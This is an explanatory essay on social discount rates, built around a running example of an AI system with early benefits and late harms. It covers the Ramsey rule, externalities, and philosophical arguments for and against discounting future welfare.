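# Should a social planner weight future harms more than current users do?

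## Discount rates, planners and users

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a cost or benefit loses weight in a decision because it comes later. Governments apply one when they compare the cost of a hospital or flood wall today with benefits that arrive over decades. Individuals apply one too, usually implicitly, when they save, borrow or adopt a new technology. Economists have argued for about a century over whether the government's rate should be lower than the one people use for themselves. The argument matters most for technologies whose benefits come early and harms come late.

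Suppose that an AI system gives its users a benefit worth 50 units of welfare now and causes a harm worth 100 units in 50 years. Welfare here means how well people's lives go, and the 100 units are the total for everyone harmed. At a welfare discount rate of 3% a year, the harm counts for 22.3 units today, less than the benefit, so deploying the system looks right. At 0.1% a year, the harm counts for 95.1 units and deployment looks wrong. Only the discount rate differs between the two cases, and the verdict changes at a rate of about 1.4%.

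The rate in this example is the pure rate of time preference, ρ: the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight only because it comes later. To find the present weight of welfare t years away, multiply it by e^(−ρt). At 3% over 50 years the multiplier is e^(−1.5), or 0.223. Many economic models move in separate periods and use a discount factor instead, β, which is the weight on welfare one period later relative to welfare now. With periods of a year, β is about 0.970 at a rate of 3% and 0.999 at 0.1%, so a high β means a low ρ. (Compounding once a year, as government tables do, gives 22.8 for the harm at 3% instead of 22.3.)

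### The planner and the representative agent

A social planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses policy to maximise some weighted sum of everyone's welfare. No government works like this, but economists who use the device have to state what they think a policy is for. In the standard version, which Greaves sets out in *Discounting for climate change*, the planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, multiplies each date's total by a weight for that date, and adds up the results. This version takes the size of the population as given and, in its usual simplified form, ignores the gap between rich and poor people living at the same time. It does not require discounting welfare, since the weights for all dates could be 1.

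The representative agent is a single imagined person whose preferences stand for those of the people alive and choosing today. The current users of an AI system, the people who decide today whether to use it, are representative agents in this sense. In some models the agent is a family line. Groth (2014), in *The Ramsey Model*, describes a dynasty whose living members care about their own consumption and their descendants' welfare. The agent's ρ then covers both how much people care about their own old age and how much they care about their great-grandchildren, and there is no obvious reason for the two to be equal.

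A discount rate that economists infer from people's behaviour can reflect several motives, not all of them pure time preference (ρ). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which examines how much extinction risk a planner would accept in exchange for AI-driven growth, lists myopia, bounded rationality and the fear of death or human extinction among these motives. Someone who gives little weight to the 2070s because she expects to be dead need not think that welfare matters less for coming later. So it helps to separate ρ from two risks: the individual death risk m, the yearly chance that a given person dies of ordinary causes, and the extinction risk M, the yearly chance that humanity ends. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, part of the British government's rules for appraising public projects, already makes a similar separation, with 0.5% for pure time preference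 and another 1% for catastrophic risk.

In most of economics, the planner and the representative agent have the same preferences. According to Caplin and Leahy's *The Social Discount Rate* (2000), economists almost universally choose the consumption path that gives the representative agent the most utility, and so assume that society's discount rate equals the private one. Caplin and Leahy reject this practice and argue that a benevolent planner will generally give the future more weight. Under the standard practice, though, a planner evaluating the AI system uses the users' 3% discount rate and counts the harm at 22.3.

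### The Ramsey rule

Governments mostly appraise projects in money, and money needs a second rate. The consumption discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which an extra unit of consumption, as opposed to welfare, loses weight. The Ramsey rule links the two. It takes its name from Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called it "ethically indefensible" for a government to discount later welfare at all:

r = ρ + ηg

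Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η, the curvature of utility, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer.

The rule comes from asking how much consumption is worth giving up today so that someone can have one more unit next year. If ρ is above zero, the later unit gets less weight simply because it is later. It also goes to someone richer, and extra consumption does less for richer people. With η = 1, a person who consumes 2% more gets about 2% less welfare from one more unit, so growth of 2% a year reduces the unit's weight by another 2% a year. With η = 2, the reduction would be 4%. The discount rate r is the sum of the reductions for time and for growth. Formally, if an extra unit is worth c^(−η) to someone who consumes c, and consumption grows as e^(gt), the unit's value falls as e^(−ηgt). Multiplying this by the weight on later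 welfare, e^(−ρt), gives e^(−(ρ+ηg)t). With η = 1 and g = 2%, a ρ of 3% gives r = 5%, and a ρ of 0.1% gives r = 2.1%.

The harm in the AI example is measured in units of welfare, so ρ is the right rate for it. The 100 units already describe how much worse people's lives go in 50 years, given how rich those people are by then. Discounting the harm at r would adjust for their wealth twice. If the system instead destroyed 100 units of consumption in 50 years, r would be the right rate, and the loss would have a present value of 8.2 units at r = 5% or 35.0 at r = 2.1%.

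Doing the whole calculation in money gives the same answer. After 50 years of 2% growth, people consume 2.72 times as much as today. With η = 1, an extra unit of consumption does them 1/2.72 as much good, so a harm of 100 units of welfare equals a loss of about 272 units of consumption. Discounted to today, that loss comes to 22.3 at 5%, the same as before, and 95.1 at 2.1%.

The same issue arises in British health policy. The Treasury's standard rate has long been 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growth with η = 1. Health benefits got a rate of 1.5%, on the argument that the growth term is irrelevant to them because a year of good health does a person no less good if she is richer. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend scrapping the separate rate and converting health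 into money in each year before discounting it like everything else. They do not think the old method was strictly wrong. They point out that the two methods give practically the same result if the money value of health rises by 2% a year, and that using one method for every department is simpler.

People who talk about "the discount rate" often don't specify which of the two they mean. The best-known example is the Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change. Caplin and Leahy (2023), in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*, give its discount rate as 0.1%, while Greaves gives it as 1.4%. Both are right, because the first figure is ρ and the second is r. The consumption rate is also called the "social rate of discount", as Heal notes in *Discounting*, which adds to the confusion.

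Greaves collects the figures behind several published rates. The last two columns below apply them to a harm of 100 units in 50 years, first in welfare and then in consumption. (The French report's rates officially covered only the first 30 years.)

| Source of the figures | ρ | η | g | r | Harm in welfare counts for | Harm in consumption counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review, 2007 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 95.1 | 49.7 |
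| Lebègue report (France), 2005 | 0% | 2 | 2% | 4% | 100 | 13.5 |
| Nordhaus, 2008 | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | 60.7 | 8.2 |
| Weitzman, 2007 | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 36.8 | 5.0 |

The French rate on money is 4% even though later welfare is not discounted at all, because the calculation includes an expectation that people will be much richer and gives that a lot of weight. A high r is therefore not evidence of indifference to the future. In the running example, the users' 3% is higher than any pure rate in the table and serves only as an illustration, but any ρ above 1.4% would give the same verdict on the AI system. Published values fall on both sides of 1.4%. Lee, McKitrick and Stengos (2023) put the pure rate implied by the period after 1980 at about 1.6%, which would make the harm count for 44.9.

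A government can also lower r without changing its view of ρ. In 2026 the British government cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). In the review behind the cut, Freeman and Groom left pure time preference at 0.5%. They lowered expected growth from 2% to 1.5%, raised η from 1 to 1.25, and subtracted 0.5% for the possibility of rare economic disasters, which gives 1.875%. They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, surveys and foreign guidelines, then added 1% for the risk of a typical project. They also warn against taking the Ramsey rule too literally, because it is a deliberately simple model with inputs that are hard to determine. Whether a planner should be more patient than users is a question about ρ, and a change in the official rate may have nothing to do with ρ.

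### Two reasons why users undercount the harm

Users may give the harm too little weight for two different reasons, which are easily confused. One is that most of the harm falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to someone other than the person who decides. The other is that users discount the future too steeply, if a planner should discount it less than they do.

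Suppose users bear a tenth of the harm, 10 units out of 100, and discount at 3%. They count 2.2 units, while a planner who discounts at 0.1% counts 95.1, a gap of 92.9. If users had to bear the whole harm, for example through a tax equal to the part that falls on others, but still discounted at 3%, they would count 22.3. The externality therefore accounts for 20.1 of the gap, and the difference in discount rates accounts for the other 72.8. In this example, the tax alone does not change the decision, since 22.3 is still well below the benefit of 50.

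The size of each part depends on the order of the two steps. Lowering the discount rate first raises the harm users count for their own tenth by only 7.3, to 9.5, and the externality accounts for the remaining 85.6. Either order is valid, because the harm to others is also 50 years away and pricing it requires a discount rate. But an economist who thinks the government should respect people's own discount rates will accept a tax of 20.1 and refuse one of 85.6, even though the larger tax would be enough to stop deployment. It is therefore more useful to correct the externality first, which attributes 20.1 to the externality and 72.8 to the discount rate, because this leaves the contested step for last.

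Nearly all economists accept the externality part. Greaves calls externalities "ubiquitous", and Caplin and Leahy (2023) list them among the well-known reasons for distrusting market interest rates before setting them aside to study other problems. A climate model in Millner and Heal's *Choosing the Future* (2021) shows that an externality alone can separate the market outcome from the planner's choice. In the model, identical consumers and a planner all discount welfare at the same rate, ρ. Production warms the climate, which makes everyone worse off. Each consumer is too small to affect the temperature, so each takes it as given and ignores the damage from the production behind their own investment. The planner takes that damage into account. The whole gap between the market outcome and the planner's choice is the external cost, and a tax on output equal to that cost closes it without changing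 anyone's ρ.

Some recent models of AI have the same structure. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), investors and the planner face the same cost of installing AI capacity, but the planner sees a smaller benefit because extra capacity changes wages and shared risk in ways that lead AI agents to divert more capacity from production. In *Cognitive Debt* (2026), users replace their own thinking with AI more than is good for society, and the remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which is set to match the cost that falls on others. Neither argument depends on a lower social discount rate.

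Other models leave the matter open. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, gives private decision-makers a weight β_P on the future value of people's ability to adapt, and society a larger weight β_S. These weights apply only to that value and are not yearly discount factors. The value includes people's own later performance as well as spillovers to everyone else, so a low β_P could mean that users are impatient, ignore other people, or both. In the running example, the corresponding weights on the harm would be 0.022 for users and 0.951 for the planner, and nobody could recover 20.1 and 72.8 from those two numbers. Battu describes the gap as an externality. His result that users adopt too much AI holds whichever explanation is right, but the distinction matters to anyone who wants to use that result as evidence that users discount too steeply.

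### Forecasts and future benefits

Users and planners can also disagree about what will happen, which can be mistaken for a difference in discount rates. A user who discounts at 0.1% but expects a harm of 23.5 units gives it a weight of 22.3, the same weight that a user who discounts at 3% gives to a harm of 100 units. The two would make the same decision, but only the first needs better information, and she may change her mind once she has it.

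Millner and Heal treat this as a difference between beliefs and tastes. They argue that a planner who relies on the best available evidence does not override people's preferences in the way that one who imposes her own tastes does. They also point to evidence that prices reflect beliefs. In the United States, the value of farmland depends more strongly on climate forecasts in counties where more people think that global warming is happening. An economist who inferred discount rates from land prices in the other counties could easily mistake disbelief for impatience. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) applies the same idea to AI in education. Compared with an informed planner, a "naive" school overestimates the benefit of adopting AI at every level of use, and so adopts too much. A lower discount rate would not close this gap, because the school and the planner differ in what they foresee.

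A lower ρ raises the weight of everything that happens later, good or bad. The University of York described the 2026 cut in the British rate as giving more weight to transport and hospital projects as well as to the environment. If the AI system also brought a benefit of 60 units in 50 years, the total benefit would be worth 63.4 units against 22.3 units of harm at 3%, and 107.1 against 95.1 at 0.1%, so even the patient planner would deploy it. A lower rate can sometimes favour deploying early. If deployment caused a loss of 50 units now, no later harm, and a benefit of 100 units in 50 years, users who discount at 3% would reject it and a planner at 0.1% would accept it.

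## The ethical case against discounting later welfare

In the running example, users give the harm a weight of 22.3 and a patient planner gives it 95.1. The oldest defence of the planner's figure is that welfare shouldn't count for less because it comes later. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Cambridge utilitarian Sidgwick (1907) reached this view through an argument with an egoist. If the egoist claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, and not only good for him, he has to accept that anyone else's equal happiness is just as important a part of the good. Sidgwick concluded that the time at which people live doesn't change the value of their happiness, and that we may give future people less attention only because our effects on them, and even their existence, are more uncertain.

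Sidgwick admitted that this leaves a gap. An egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, and makes no claim about the universe, has conceded nothing, so no proof will persuade him. The same is true of an AI user who simply cares more about this year than about the 2070s. The planner can't avoid the argument this way, because the planner's job is to add up everyone's welfare. So the argument, if it works, determines the planner's ρ but not the users'.

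Arthur Pigou, the main founder of welfare economics, thought people were impatient because "our telescopic faculty is defective", as quoted in Arrow (1995), *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*. In a fuller argument quoted by Caplin and Leahy, he reasoned that someone who has to consume next year instead of this year is dissatisfied now, but next year he will want to consume and will be able to. His dissatisfaction now and his satisfaction then balance, so overriding his impatience does not reduce his total satisfaction. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, said only that discounting later enjoyments "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination", and calculated how much a nation should save without discounting.

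Arrow supplies the reasoning that Ramsey left out. Moral judgements may differ between people because of some morally relevant property, but not simply because they are different people. Being richer is relevant, which is why the Ramsey rule has a growth term, but being born later is not. Arrow finds this argument persuasive but still rejects its conclusion, for reasons given below.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) that discounting within one life may be easier to defend than discounting across generations. On a theory that values satisfying people's preferences, a person's wish to have a pleasure sooner counts like any other wish, even if it is irrational. When one generation gives something up to benefit another, no single person's preference could settle the matter.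 People alive today have preferences about their great-grandchildren's lives, but the great-grandchildren will have their own, which are likely to differ.

### Parfit and Cowen on the usual reasons

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the standard reasons for discounting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and again with Cowen in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They argue that many of these reasons concern a factor that tends to change over time, such as the reliability of forecasts. In those cases the planner should measure the factor directly, since a discount for time will give the wrong answer whenever the factor doesn't change as the discount assumes.

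Take uncertainty. Forecasts about 2076 are worse than forecasts about next year, so a planner may think that the harm of 100 units has only a 60% chance of happening. She should then count 60 units. Discounting a certain harm at 1% for 50 years gives almost the same number, 60.7, which is perhaps why people confuse the two. But the 1% rate would shrink every harm 50 years away by the same proportion, including harms that are certain and harms that become more likely with time. A container of nuclear waste is more likely to have leaked after 5,000 years than after five. As Arrow notes, rules on nuclear waste demand a very low chance of rupture over ten thousand years, and even a modest discount rate would give practically no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away. (The chance that nobody will be alive to suffer the harm is a separate matter, which belongs with extinction risk.)

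Opportunity cost is a better reason to discount, but it applies to money rather than welfare. If investments return 5% a year, compounded continuously, 8.2 units of consumption invested today grow to 100 in 50 years. A government could deploy the AI system, invest the 8.2 units and later compensate the people who lose 100 units of consumption. That supports discounting consumption at the return the government can get. The argument fails when no one compensates the people harmed, and money can't make up for some losses of welfare, such as death.

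Greater wealth later is also a good reason for a discount, but the growth term ηg already covers it. That term can be negative. If consumption fell by 1% a year and η were 2, it would be −2%, and an extra unit of consumption would count for more the later it came.

Two reasons for discounting remain, because they concern how much people living now owe future people rather than facts that vary with time. One is that setting ρ to zero would require too much of the living. The other is that people may favour those close to them.

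### How much a zero rate asks of the living

Arrow calculates how much a society should save if it doesn't discount later welfare. In his model, each unit of capital yields a fixed output α every year, which society either consumes or saves to build more capital. With ρ = 0, the Ramsey rule requires α = ηg, so consumption should grow at α/η a year. Capital has to grow at the same rate, and it grows at sα if society saves a share s of its income. Setting sα equal to α/η gives s = 1/η, so the required saving rate doesn't depend on how productive capital is.

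With η = 2, society should save 50% of its income. With η = 1.5, which Arrow takes as the upper end of the published estimates, it should save 67%. As η falls towards 1, the saving rate rises towards 100%. At exactly 1 there is no best plan, because saving a little more improves any plan that leaves something to consume. Arrow calls even a rate of two thirds "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

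Ramsey had met the same problem. In his example, a family earning £500 a year should save about £300. Under his rule, saving multiplied by the value of an extra pound of consumption equals the gap between the family's present welfare and the highest attainable level, which he called Bliss. A family that spends £200 has a welfare of 3 on his scale, against 8 for Bliss, and an extra pound is worth 1/60 of a point, so saving £300 satisfies the rule (300/60 = 8 − 3). He remarked that the rate was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest", but he kept his view about discounting.

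Arrow concludes that ρ must be positive and tentatively suggests 1%, but this does little to solve the problem he raises. When ρ is positive, the saving rate in his model is (1 − ρ/α)/η. If capital yields 5% and η = 1.5, a ρ of 1% lowers the saving rate from 67% to 53%, which most people would still find incredible. A 20% saving rate would require a ρ of 3.5%, which is higher than every pure rate in the table in the previous section. Anyone who accepts Arrow's method should therefore either choose a ρ well above 1% or doubt the model.

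There is good reason to doubt the model, because it assumes that capital never becomes less productive as it accumulates and that saving is the only source of growth. Suppose instead that returns do fall, that technology drives long-run growth at rate g, and that capital earns a third of national income, roughly the textbook figure. With ρ = 0, the long-run return on capital is ηg. Capital's share of income equals its return times the ratio of capital to income, so the ratio is (1/3)/(ηg). Keeping capital growing at g then takes savings of g times that ratio, or 1/(3η) of income. At η = 1.5 this is 22% before allowing for wear and tear, a rate that real economies reach. Ramsey had already noted that inventions that make income easier to earn are a reason to save less.

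Parfit and Cowen have a more general reply, which would hold even if the true figure were 67%. If the objection is that no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, the planner should adopt that limit directly. Discounting is a poor substitute because, at 3% a year, a disaster 500 years away counts for about three ten-millionths of its size, so a planner could ignore it even if preventing it required almost no sacrifice. A limit on sacrifice also may not be reached in the cases at issue. Not deploying the AI system means forgoing a benefit of 50 units once, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up two thirds of income for ever.

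### Infinitely many generations

Arrow also relies on a more abstract argument by Tjalling Koopmans, an economist who studied preferences over endless streams of consumption. Arrow calls it a "crushing answer" to those who want all generations treated alike. Hammond, an economist who has written on these lectures, considers it stronger than the argument about sacrifice and saving rates, because Koopmans claims that refusing to discount leads to a logical inconsistency.

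In Arrow's restatement, output is constant and perishable, and only the first generation can invest. Each unit it gives up produces a small extra amount for every later generation, forever. If the extra amount is worth 0.001 units of welfare a year, it repays a sacrifice of one unit after 1,000 years, and the gains then continue without limit. So with ρ = 0, it would always be better for the first generation to give up more, however much it has already given up.

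The inconsistency itself is easiest to see in a result close to one that another economist, Peter Diamond, published in 1965. Three conditions look reasonable for a planner who ranks whole histories:

- Swapping the welfare of two generations leaves a history exactly as good as before.
- Raising one generation's welfare without lowering anyone else's makes a history better.
- The ranking is continuous: if a series of histories, all equally good, comes closer and closer to some final history, then the final one is equally good too.

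The first condition implies that a history in which the first generation has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0 is exactly as good as one in which only the tenth generation, or only the millionth, has the 1. As the 1 moves to later generations, the histories get closer to one in which everyone has 0, in the sense that they match it for longer. The third condition then implies that the history of zeros is as good as the original. But the second condition implies that it is worse, so no ranking can satisfy all three.

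This kind of continuity arguably assumes impatience already, because it treats a difference in the remote future as small. But the conflict remains in Diamond's own theorem, which counts two histories as close only if welfare is close at every date.

Discounting avoids the conflict by dropping the first condition, neutrality between generations, which has the clearest moral appeal. Koopmans himself kept what he called "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations. A planner can instead drop continuity, or give up on ranking every pair of histories. She might, for example, rank one history above another if its running total of welfare eventually becomes larger and stays larger, and leave a pair unranked if the larger total keeps switching between them. Ramsey added up the amounts by which each year falls short of Bliss, a sum that can be finite even when total welfare is not.

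The result also does not determine how large ρ should be, since a rate of 0.0001% a year removes the conflict as completely as 3% does. If humanity has even a small constant chance of ending each year, the problem may not arise. At 0.1% a year, the expected future is 1,000 years long, and adding up welfare over it needs no pure time preference. Koopmans and Diamond give a planner a reason to think carefully about infinity, but their work does not justify giving a harm in 50 years a weight of 22.3.

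### Favouring one's own descendants

Parents care more about their children than about strangers, and most people think they should. If they may also care more about their grandchildren than about descendants in the year 2500, something like a positive ρ might follow. The most careful defence of this idea is Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* (δ is his symbol for ρ), which calls it discounting for kinship. Mogensen accepts the usual objection that a person's place in time can't lower her moral status, but replies that discounting for kinship doesn't require lowering it. He cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking that they have a lower status. His reasons are agent-relative, meaning they come from his relationship to her and aren't reasons for everybody.

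One of Parfit's two objections to using this idea as a basis for ordinary discounting was that special relationships make no difference when it comes to inflicting grave harm. Mogensen answers with the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. Many people think it would be wrong to divert it if the one were your own child, so relationships do seem to matter. But the example only shows that people have extra reason not to harm their own children. A planner who wants to deploy the AI system needs a permission to harm distant people for the sake of nearer ones, and few people think a father may push a stranger under the trolley to save his daughter.

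Mogensen also points out that large policies change who is born. The people who suffer from a policy in 200 years might never have existed without it, so on some accounts it didn't harm them. He takes this only as a difficulty for Parfit's emphasis on harming, and does not conclude that their suffering is unimportant.

Parfit also objected that kinship can't support a constant rate. Kinship gives descendants extra weight on top of what any stranger is owed, so a remote descendant can never count for less than a stranger alive today. Suppose that people give a stranger a weight of 1 and their own child a weight of 10, and that the extra 9 halves with each generation of 30 years. Grandchildren then count for 5.5, great-grandchildren for 3.25, and remote descendants for slightly more than 1. The implied ρ is 2.0% between children and grandchildren, falls to 0.7% by the fifth step, and then approaches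 zero.

A discount rate that falls over time makes generations disagree. Ramsey saw in 1928 that if his contemporaries discounted the next fifty years more steeply than later ones, they would compare 2000 with 2050 at the low rate, while people alive in 2000 would use the high one. The philosopher John Broome regards such incoherence as incompatible with rational policymaking. Mogensen replies that inconsistency is a fault in one person's attitudes, and that successive generations are different people with different children. This seems right, but it means that kinship can justify only a falling rate, not the constant ρ that most economic models use.

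Mogensen then limits the argument. A constant rate of 1.5% over 500 years would let one living person outweigh 1,710 descendants. On the principle above, that is acceptable only to someone who would also put one of his own people before 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks shows too much clan loyalty. Kinship also gives no reason to discount the welfare of people who aren't one's descendants. For many citizens of rich countries, the people in poor countries whom climate change will harm are strangers whether they live now or in 2150, so the right ρ between those living now and those living in 2150 is zero. And since each person has different descendants, a government would have no common rate to apply.

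To deal with the last two limits, Mogensen suggests that the relevant agent is sometimes the whole of living humanity. To make this idea less strange, he describes a case in which Hiroko and Nadezhda can save two of three drowning people, but only by acting together. The three are Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger to both women. Together the mothers have most reason to save the two children, although neither has any reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger. In the same way, the next generation as a whole are the children of everyone now living. Mogensen applies this to problems that need international coordination, such as climate change, dangerous biotechnology and risks from AI.

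A social planner who speaks for the people now alive may share their reasons to favour their children. Those reasons do not apply to a planner who is a disinterested spectator, the figure Arrow has in mind when he explains why moral judgements should apply to everyone alike. Sidgwick's planner is clearly such a spectator, and so is any planner who gives weight to everyone's welfare because it is theirs.

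Even a planner who acts on behalf of people now alive may discount later welfare at a rate of zero, or close to it. Mogensen thinks that favouring oneself over one's descendants is always optional, and that we are required to favour nearer descendants over remoter ones only slightly, much less than we are permitted to. A permission to discount gives no reason to object to a planner who chooses not to. The best reply is that the permission belongs to the people who would make the sacrifice, and that a planner can't waive it for them. But that reply concerns respect for people's choices, not how much later welfare is worth.

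Kinship does not remove the worry about excessive sacrifice either. Mogensen thinks the weight on a descendant's welfare should probably never fall below 1/500, apart from any discount for extinction, so the interests of a large enough future population would still dominate the sum. He accepts that the living may owe very great sacrifices. Arrow instead supposes that each generation knows it should treat all generations equally but isn't willing to sacrifice itself completely, and he works out how much each would save if it chose for itself in turn. They save as if someone had discounted the whole future at a constant rate, even though every generation would like all later ones to be treated alike. On this account, a positive ρ describes what generations will do, and the ethically ideal ρ is still zero.

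### Stern, Nordhaus and the surveys

The best-known dispute over these arguments is between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, on how fast the world should cut greenhouse gas emissions. Stern rejects pure time preference as ethically indefensible, so his rate for time alone is zero. Economists usually list his ρ as 0.1%, but that figure is his allowance for the yearly chance that humanity dies out. Mogensen gives Nordhaus's rate as 1.5%, while Greaves's survey gives 1%. A harm of 100 units of welfare a century from now counts for 90.5 at Stern's 0.1% and 22.3 at 1.5%. In the AI example, where the harm is 50 years away, the verdict changes at 1.4%, so it depends on which figure for Nordhaus is used.

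Nordhaus attributed Stern's view to "the British utilitarian tradition", which is itself disputed. But as Mogensen points out, John Rawls, the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, also saw no grounds for discounting future well-being merely because it comes later. The ethical case for a zero ρ therefore doesn't require utilitarianism, although a planner who adds up welfare does resemble a utilitarian.

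The pure rate, ρ, explains less of the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus than is often thought. In Greaves's figures, their discount rates on consumption differ by 3.6 percentage points, and ρ accounts for only 0.9 of that. The remaining 2.7 comes from the growth term, because Nordhaus assumes faster growth and a higher η. If Nordhaus adopted Stern's ρ of 0.1% and changed nothing else, a loss of 100 units of consumption in 50 years would count for 12.9 instead of 8.2, still far below Stern's 49.7. Someone who fully accepts Sidgwick's and Ramsey's arguments could therefore still agree with Nordhaus on growth and η, and so on most of the difference.

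Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked more than 200 experts on discounting for their own values. The median pure rate was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero, but a minority of high answers, up to 8%, pulled the mean up to 1.1%. For the rate on consumption, answers ran from 0% to 10% with a median of 2%, yet more than three quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable. The harm in the AI example counts for 77.9 at the median pure rate and 57.7 at the mean, so either rate would stop deployment. A count of opinions can't settle an ethical question, and most of these experts were economists, whose training gives them no special authority on what people owe to future generations. The same four researchers later put similar questions to philosophers. *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons*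 (2023) reports that the two groups support similar paths but justify them differently.

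## Counting a person's later selves

People who argue for a zero rate want a planner to overrule people's impatience on ethical grounds. Caplin and Leahy (2000; revised version published in 2004) reach a lower social rate without objecting to discounting. They begin by observing that people discount the past as well as the future. Most people would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than face it this evening, and would rather have a good meal tonight than have had one ten years ago. If past welfare counts for less, a person's ranking of the same life changes as she ages, because she gives each year the most weight while she is living through it.

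Suppose a person lives for two periods. In the first, she gives present welfare a weight of 1 and later welfare a weight of β, say 0.9. In the second, she gives present welfare a weight of 1 and past welfare a weight of φ, which is below 1. In the first period she prefers a unit of welfare now to a unit later, but in the second she wishes she had chosen the later unit. She regrets her choice even though nothing surprised her, and she would make it again if she relived the first period.

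This differs from a failure of self-control, because people who discount the future at a constant rate stick to their plans. They disagree with their earlier selves only about choices they have already made. Caplin and Leahy apply the point to addiction. In the standard economic model, a rational smoker weighs the pleasure against the later harms and decides to smoke, which suggests that having the option makes her better off. But she may regret it once the pleasure is over and the harms have arrived. A technology with early benefits and late harms has the same structure.

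### The planner's weights

A planner who wants to serve this person has to decide which of her rankings to use. Economists usually use only today's, a practice Caplin and Leahy call the "dictatorship of the present". They instead treat the person in each period as a separate self, and their planner maximises a weighted sum of all the selves' rankings.

In a three-period example with β = 0.9, each self puts no weight on the past, and the planner weights the selves equally. The first self gives welfare in the three periods weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The second gives 0, 1 and 0.9, and the third gives 0, 0 and 1. Adding these up period by period gives the planner's weights of 1, 1.9 and 2.71. The weights rise because each later period matters to one more self.

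The result depends on φ, the weight people put on welfare one period ago. The table repeats the calculation for other values of φ.

| φ | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 3 relative to period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.90 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 2.80 | 2.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.90 | 2.71 | 0.90 |
| 1.11 | 3.35 | 3.01 | 2.71 | 0.81 |
| Today's self alone | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

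The planner gives the future more weight when people care less about the past. If people discount the past as they discount the future, the middle of life gets the most weight because it is closest on average to all the selves. The planner discounts exactly as today's self does only when φ equals 1/β, which is 1.11 here.

The same reasoning works for any number of periods. For any two neighbouring periods, a self who lives in the earlier one or before it gives the later period β times the weight of the earlier. A self who lives in the later period or after it gives the later period 1/φ times the weight of the earlier, which is more than β whenever φ is below 1/β. The planner's ratio is an average of these two ratios, so it then exceeds β if she gives any weight to a self from the later period onwards.

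The choice that today's self ranks highest is therefore the most present-oriented of the efficient choices. A choice is efficient if no alternative would suit one self better without suiting another worse. In the summary of their published article, Caplin and Leahy call what private citizens choose the "most short‐sighted Pareto optimum".

### How much weight later selves need

Giving a person's current and later selves equal weight has a drastic effect when people give the past no weight. In the three-period case, the planner would give up 2.7 units of welfare in the first period to gain one unit in the third, whereas a planner who simply didn't discount would give up only one.

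Much smaller weights are enough to remove discounting. Suppose that today's self has a weight of 1, each later self has a weight of 1 − β, which is 0.05 when β = 0.95, and people give the past no weight. Welfare in the second period then gets a weight of 0.95 from today's self and 0.05 from the self living in that period, for a total of 1. Welfare in the third period gets 0.9025, 0.0475 and 0.05 from the first, second and third selves, which also total 1, as do the weights in every later period. Caplin and Leahy find it surprising that such low weights make the planner so patient, but there are many later selves. After 20 periods their combined weight equals that of today's self, and after 50 it is two and a half times as large.

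In the running example, suppose the users who enjoy the benefit now also suffer the harm in 50 years, discount at 3%, and give the past no weight. Today's self counts the harm at 22.3, and each later self counts it at more, up to 100 for the self who suffers it. If the planner counts one later self for each of the 50 years, a weight of about 0.01 on each is enough to raise the harm to 50 and change the verdict. If users discount the past at 3% too, later selves also place some value on the benefit, so the required weight rises to about 0.02.

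This argument doesn't cover harms that arrive after a person's death, because she then has no self to object. Even within a lifetime, the planner should allow for the individual death risk m, because a later self counts only if she exists. If one percentage point of the users' 3% discount rate reflects this risk, the weights that would otherwise remove discounting leave a rate of 1%.

Caliendo and Findley (2016), in *Dynamic Consistency and Regret*, apply the theory to pensions. Their worker lives from 25 to 80, retires at 65 on 40% of his former income, earns 1% on his savings and discounts the future at 2%. If he also discounts the past at 2%, he wishes on the day he retires that he had saved three times as much as he did. A planner who gives equal weight to his self at every age would have made him save about twice as much as he did. Equal weights have a less drastic effect here than in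 the three-period case because the older selves still give some weight to his youth.

The theory shows that the planner should be more patient, but not by how much. Caplin and Leahy discuss several ways to choose the weights. Equal weights look fair, but if the future has no end, no single period makes any difference to the total. Requiring the planner to stick to her own plans narrows the choice to a family of weights, one for each discount rate at or below people's own. Economists could also study how people choose on behalf of others. A planner who picks 1 − β because it makes the discount rate zero has already decided that the rate should be zero, which Ramsey argued for directly.

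A planner may also discount the welfare of later selves. Her discount rate over long horizons then approaches either people's own rate or the rate she applies to later selves, whichever is lower. If she discounts later selves as steeply as people discount their own future welfare, she is almost as impatient as they are when she compares two neighbouring years in the distant future.

### Does the past count for less?

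A person's rankings stay the same over time only if she gives past welfare more weight than present welfare, and more weight the further back it lies. At β = 0.95, a thirty-year-old would have to care four times as much about an apple she ate at the age of three as about one she could eat today. If everyone had such preferences, all of a person's selves would agree and the planner would have no reason to depart from today's ranking. But this would also require more patient people to give the past less weight than impatient people do, and Caplin and Leahy see no reason to expect such a coincidence.

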